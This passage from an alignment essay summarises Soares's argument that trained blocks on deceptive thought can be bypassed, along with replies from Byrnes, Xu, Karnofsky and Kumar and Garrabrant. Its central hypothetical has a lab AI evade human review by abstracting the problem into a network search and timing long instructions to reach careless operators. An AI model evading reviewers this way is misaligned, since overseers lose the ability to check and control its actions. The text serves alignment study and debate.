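The estimate is absurd, but the AI has been learning from an incomplete record. Its developers didn't let it remember when reviewers discarded its instructions, a precaution taken from earlier research on making AI systems safe to interrupt. Its record therefore contains only the growing delays and no evidence that the worst outcome is a rejected request.

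The AI can ask how to avoid delays, though not how to avoid review. It tries to shorten the instructions but finds that it would lose too many experiments. It then searches the records for patterns and finds that delays depend on how unfamiliar the instructions are and on the kind of questions the operators ask that day. These thoughts are close to being about the reviewers, so the block stops them.

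Another part of the AI, which monitors its progress, detects only that a promising line of work has stalled. It restarts the work, which stalls again, and then tries a general technique for hard problems, which is to restate the problem in abstract terms and solve that version. The AI represents the lab as a network of points and weighted connections, a format it also uses for strategy games and for routing data. Some of the points represent operators, and the weights represent how carefully they tend to check. A brute-force search finds a solution: wait for a particular weekday and send the long instructions after about a dozen much shorter ones.

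An outsider would see this as a plan for getting past the reviewers. The block doesn't stop it because it has never operated on networks of this kind, and extending it to them might make the AI worse at games and routing.

The AI then translates the solution back into ordinary terms and discovers that it already had all the knowledge it needed, so something else must have caused the stalls. It finds that its thoughts don't run normally on some subjects, treats this as a fault, and starts to fix it.

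Soares calls the story fanciful and expects the reasoning of real systems to be stranger and harder to read. Commenting on a draft, Mark Xu of the Alignment Research Center, another nonprofit, asked why the AI's nearest workaround would be a network problem and not something far more mundane. Soares agreed that the question was fair. A mundane workaround would make the story more believable, but developers would also be more likely to find it in training and block it.

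### The argument without the story

A later reviewer of the essay, who counted it as a substantial influence, wanted the idea developed with less reliance on stories. In outline, the argument is:

1. Deceiving the operators would sometimes help the AI achieve its goals. This is a fact about the world, not a property of any of the AI's thoughts.
2. An AI that can do difficult research is good at finding and exploiting useful facts in general, largely by combining general techniques in new ways.
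3. Training can block recognizably deceptive thoughts, but it can't block the general techniques without crippling the AI.
4. As the AI becomes more capable, it will therefore probably find some combination of permitted steps that exploits the fact.

*Truth and Advantage* (Soares, 2023) illustrates this with an AI whose developers want it to believe that the Earth is flat. Feeding it flat-Earth texts may work while it is weak. A more capable AI will eventually come across the shadows that Eratosthenes used to measure the Earth. At noon on midsummer's day, the sun is overhead at Syene in southern Egypt, but about 7.2 degrees away from overhead at Alexandria, some 800 kilometers to the north. If the Earth is round, then

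circumference ≈ 800 km × 360 / 7.2 = 40,000 km

Those two shadows would also fit a flat Earth with the sun only about 6,300 kilometers up. A third measurement, 4,000 kilometers north of Syene, would show which is right, because the angle there would be 36 degrees on a round Earth and about 32 on a flat one.

Soares argues that developers may be unable to catch the forbidden belief early and train against it, because it may never exist in a faint form. The AI's understanding of shadows, maps and trigonometry develops gradually, and the AI can then reach the conclusion all at once. Blocking one line of reasoning leaves others, because the conclusion follows logically from things the AI needs to know.

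Soares then claims that if it is hard to keep an AI from noticing a fact, it is hard for similar reasons to keep it from using an advantage. He admits he makes this claim "without much defense". It is the weakest step in his argument, because whether an AI uses an advantage depends on what the AI wants, unlike a fact such as the Earth being round.

### Which premises are empirical

Whether deception would help the AI depends on its goals and on how the operators run the lab. In the story, the AI would have had much less reason to evade review if it could have remembered that a rejected request does no lasting harm.

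More capable AIs are better at combining techniques. The older models that never silently combined two facts about birth years could not have carried out Soares's plot, but newer AI has combined ideas well enough to disprove Erdős's conjecture.

How far a trained block reaches can also be tested, and the results are mixed. The models that played Taboo concealed their secret word in English but revealed it much more readily in other languages, which is a small version of the escape by translation. But the edit that removed race from models' activations also worked when the clue was the applicant's college, which wasn't used to build the edit. Neither experiment involved a model pursuing a goal that the block obstructed.

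Soares warns that early success would be poor evidence. A weak AI may have only the obvious routes to deception, so training that closes them will appear to have solved the problem.

### Two ways out and what they cost

Soares allows that developers could solve the problem in two ways. One is to build an AI whose goals deception really doesn't serve. However hard such an AI thought about whether to deceive its operators, it would always conclude that it shouldn't, so developers wouldn't need to block it from thinking about deception. But Soares considers this as hard as solving the whole alignment problem.

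Alternatively, developers could build an AI that never happens to combine its techniques in a way that exploits the fact. Soares thinks this is what people have in mind when they expect honesty to be easy to train. He doesn't consider it impossible, but he thinks developers would need to understand the AI well enough to recognize when harmless steps were adding up to deception. They would probably want to approve the subjects it thinks about and have it alert them whenever a new combination of techniques sharply raised its expected chance of success. They would also need many skilled people to review the alerts.

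Training an AI to avoid openly deceptive thoughts takes away little of its ability, because few tasks require them. Preventing it from combining techniques in new ways would take away most of the ability that makes it worth building. Researchers routinely look at a problem from another angle, or solve a simpler version and apply the solution to the original. Reviewing each new combination would preserve more of that ability but slow the work down, and the trouble in the story began with delays caused by review.

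Even the narrow block in the story does some harm. If the AI were free to think about the reviewers, it could ask them why long instructions take so long, and it would learn that the lab was in no danger. The block rules out this honest solution along with the dishonest ones.

### Whether an aversion can become a goal

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, argued in reply that the AI in the story was bound to fail because of how Soares had set it up. It applied all its intelligence to solving the engineering problem, a goal it endorsed, and none to being honest, which was only a set of reflexes that got in the way. If the AI also had an equally strong desire to be honest, and endorsed that desire on reflection, it would look for ways its plans might mislead people and be glad to find and fix them.

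Byrnes used the example of a hot stove to suggest how punishment might produce a desire not to have a certain desire. Touching the stove hurts, so the thought of touching it becomes unpleasant. Wanting to touch it makes touching it more likely, so the thought of wanting to touch it becomes unpleasant too. An AI punished for deception might similarly come to want not to want to deceive.

Another participant objected that deception is much harder to identify than touching a stove. Developers would have to punish whatever their crude detectors picked up, and the AI would then have to work out what the punishments had in common. To do that, it would have to notice that some of its thoughts were blocked and investigate why, as the AI in the story does. It might well conclude that the blocks were obstacles to its real goal. The objector also thought that training favors the concrete engineering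 goal over a prohibition on a vast and poorly defined class of behavior.

Byrnes agreed that this could happen but not that it must. Honesty gets in the way of engineering, but engineering equally gets in the way of honesty, so he saw no reason why the engineering goal must always win. He gave the example of an agent that values two things, *A* and *B*, according to

U = log A + log B

Suppose an agent divides a fixed amount of effort between two things it wants, and each grows in proportion to the effort spent on it. The agent does best by splitting its effort equally. As either one approaches zero, the value of a little more of it grows without limit, so the agent never gives up either, and it has no reason to rewrite its own goals. This proves that two competing desires can remain in balance. It doesn't show that training would produce such an agent, and an agent that traded honesty against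 engineering in this way would still deceive people when the gain was large enough.

Byrnes called punishment a "really crap" plan, partly because punishing an AI for deception also punishes it for getting caught. He also found it plausible that rewards create desires that an AI endorses more readily than punishments do, since an AI that finds deception unpleasant to think about may avoid checking whether its own plans are deceptive. When a third participant argued that the approach would definitely fail, Byrnes agreed only that it would probably fail.

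Others suggested giving the AI a check that also covers attempts to get around the check. They compared such an AI to a business whose owners refuse to break certain rules. If someone proposed hiring contractors to carry out whatever plan a blind search recommends, the owners would see this as a way around their rules. The reply was that such a check would have to use all of the AI's abilities and improve along with them, that it would then be a goal in its own right, and that nobody knew how to instill a goal that thoroughly.

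*Thoughts On (Solving) Deep Deception* reaches a similar view. The AI in the story could understand that its plan deceives people, but it doesn't think about it. If it had the goal of not deceiving people, avoiding this kind of deception would depend on whether it was capable enough to notice it. But developers can't give it that goal just by keeping it away from certain thoughts.

### How confident Soares is

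Soares had already considered trained aversions in *Truth and Advantage*, which he wrote some months before he published it. He expects that a more capable AI will find points of view from which its aversions don't apply, and that deception will still be advantageous. He compares this to Paul Tibbets, who dropped the atomic bomb on Hiroshima even though his mother presumably taught him not to hurt people. The comparison is loose, because Tibbets didn't need to hide from himself that the bomb would kill people.

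Soares's reply to Xu is closer to his disagreement with Byrnes. Xu had suggested that the AI failed to understand the consequences of its own reasoning. Soares answered that the hard part is making an AI care about reporting its reasoning, not making it understand that reasoning. He and Byrnes therefore agree that the AI has to care about honesty, but they disagree about how likely simple training is to make it care.

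Soares also qualifies his position with "probably". The closest thing to a numerical estimate comes from his exchange with Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grantmaker Open Philanthropy. Karnofsky summarized the exchange in *Discussion with Nate Soares on a key alignment difficulty* (Karnofsky, 2023), which Soares reviewed before publication.

Karnofsky and Soares discussed an AI trained to imitate a safety researcher, which Karnofsky chose because it seemed unusually safe. Soares argued that to predict the researcher's next step on a truly new problem, the AI would have to learn general habits such as removing obstacles, keeping its options open and rethinking its goals. Because people do these things constantly and in every kind of situation, he expected the AI to learn them before it learned to avoid obviously dangerous actions, and he expected them to carry over better to unfamiliar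 situations. He was about 85% confident of this.

Soares said his confidence came from imagining a game in which one player describes how the AI might go wrong after training and the other points to a training example that would have corrected it. They continue until one has to resort to something far-fetched. He expected to win, but acknowledged that the game is hard to judge because everything in it is made up.

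Karnofsky thought someone who had studied the matter more closely could perhaps be 70% confident of the failure, but he considered it much less likely. He doubted that good research requires an AI to rethink its goals so deeply, and thought a realistic amount of training might be enough to prevent egregious acts. As a test, he proposed that Soares should become less confident if AI systems trained much as they were in 2023 did serious alignment research without much sign of reflecting on their goals, and no disaster followed. Soares was less hopeful that the test would give a clear result, because people already disagreed about which alignment research was any good.

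### An AI that doesn't model people

The AI in Soares's story knows about its operators but can't think about them directly. In *Thoughts on Human Models*, Kumar and Garrabrant (2019) consider AI that never learns about people. They use "human models" to mean any representation of what people want, how they think or how they behave. Withholding this knowledge would be one way to remove an AI's capacity to make inferences that depend on it.

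The main benefit they see is a more independent audit. Suppose an AI designs a city's transit system and people judge the design. If the AI knows what people approve of, it may produce a design that merely looks good. Suppose half of its designs are good, and reviewers approve 90% of the good ones and 20% of the bad ones. An approved design is then good 82% of the time. If the AI learns to make its bad designs persuasive enough that reviewers approve 80% of them, the figure drops to 53%. Avoiding human models reduces this problem but doesn't eliminate it, because developers who keep revising an AI until its designs pass review are also selecting for designs that fool them.

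Programming errors would also be less dangerous. If developers accidentally reversed the AI's objective, the result would be less harmful if that objective concerned puzzles rather than human wishes. An AI that knew little psychology would be worse at manipulating people, and one that didn't represent human values would give outsiders less to threaten. Kumar and Garrabrant also suggest two speculative benefits. Avoiding detailed models of people might prevent suffering, since such models might themselves be capable of it. Avoiding predictions about goal-directed people might also make the AI less likely to develop goal-directed parts of its own, though they think this would reduce the risk only slightly.

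Much is lost if an AI can't model people. Even if an AI can prove theorems or build things atom by atom, it is unclear how to use it to make a better future without telling it something about what people want. Explicit instructions tend to leave out things that people care about, and an AI that doesn't model people can't fill the gaps. For some tasks, imitating human thinking may work best. An AI can also learn about people from the tasks themselves. A transit system is for passengers, and even an abstract puzzle reveals something about whoever designed it.

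Kumar and Garrabrant don't regard their arguments as decisive. They conclude that developers should model people either very well or not at all, and should probably decide which early. An AI trained in virtual worlds would be much less likely to learn about people than one trained on human writing and video, so their proposal is an alternative to today's language models and can't easily be added to them.

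It might not have prevented the events at Soares's lab either. The AI began looking for a workaround because of the delays, which it would have noticed even if it knew nothing about people. It might still have learned to send short instructions first and wait for the right weekday, without being able to recognize that it was evading anyone.
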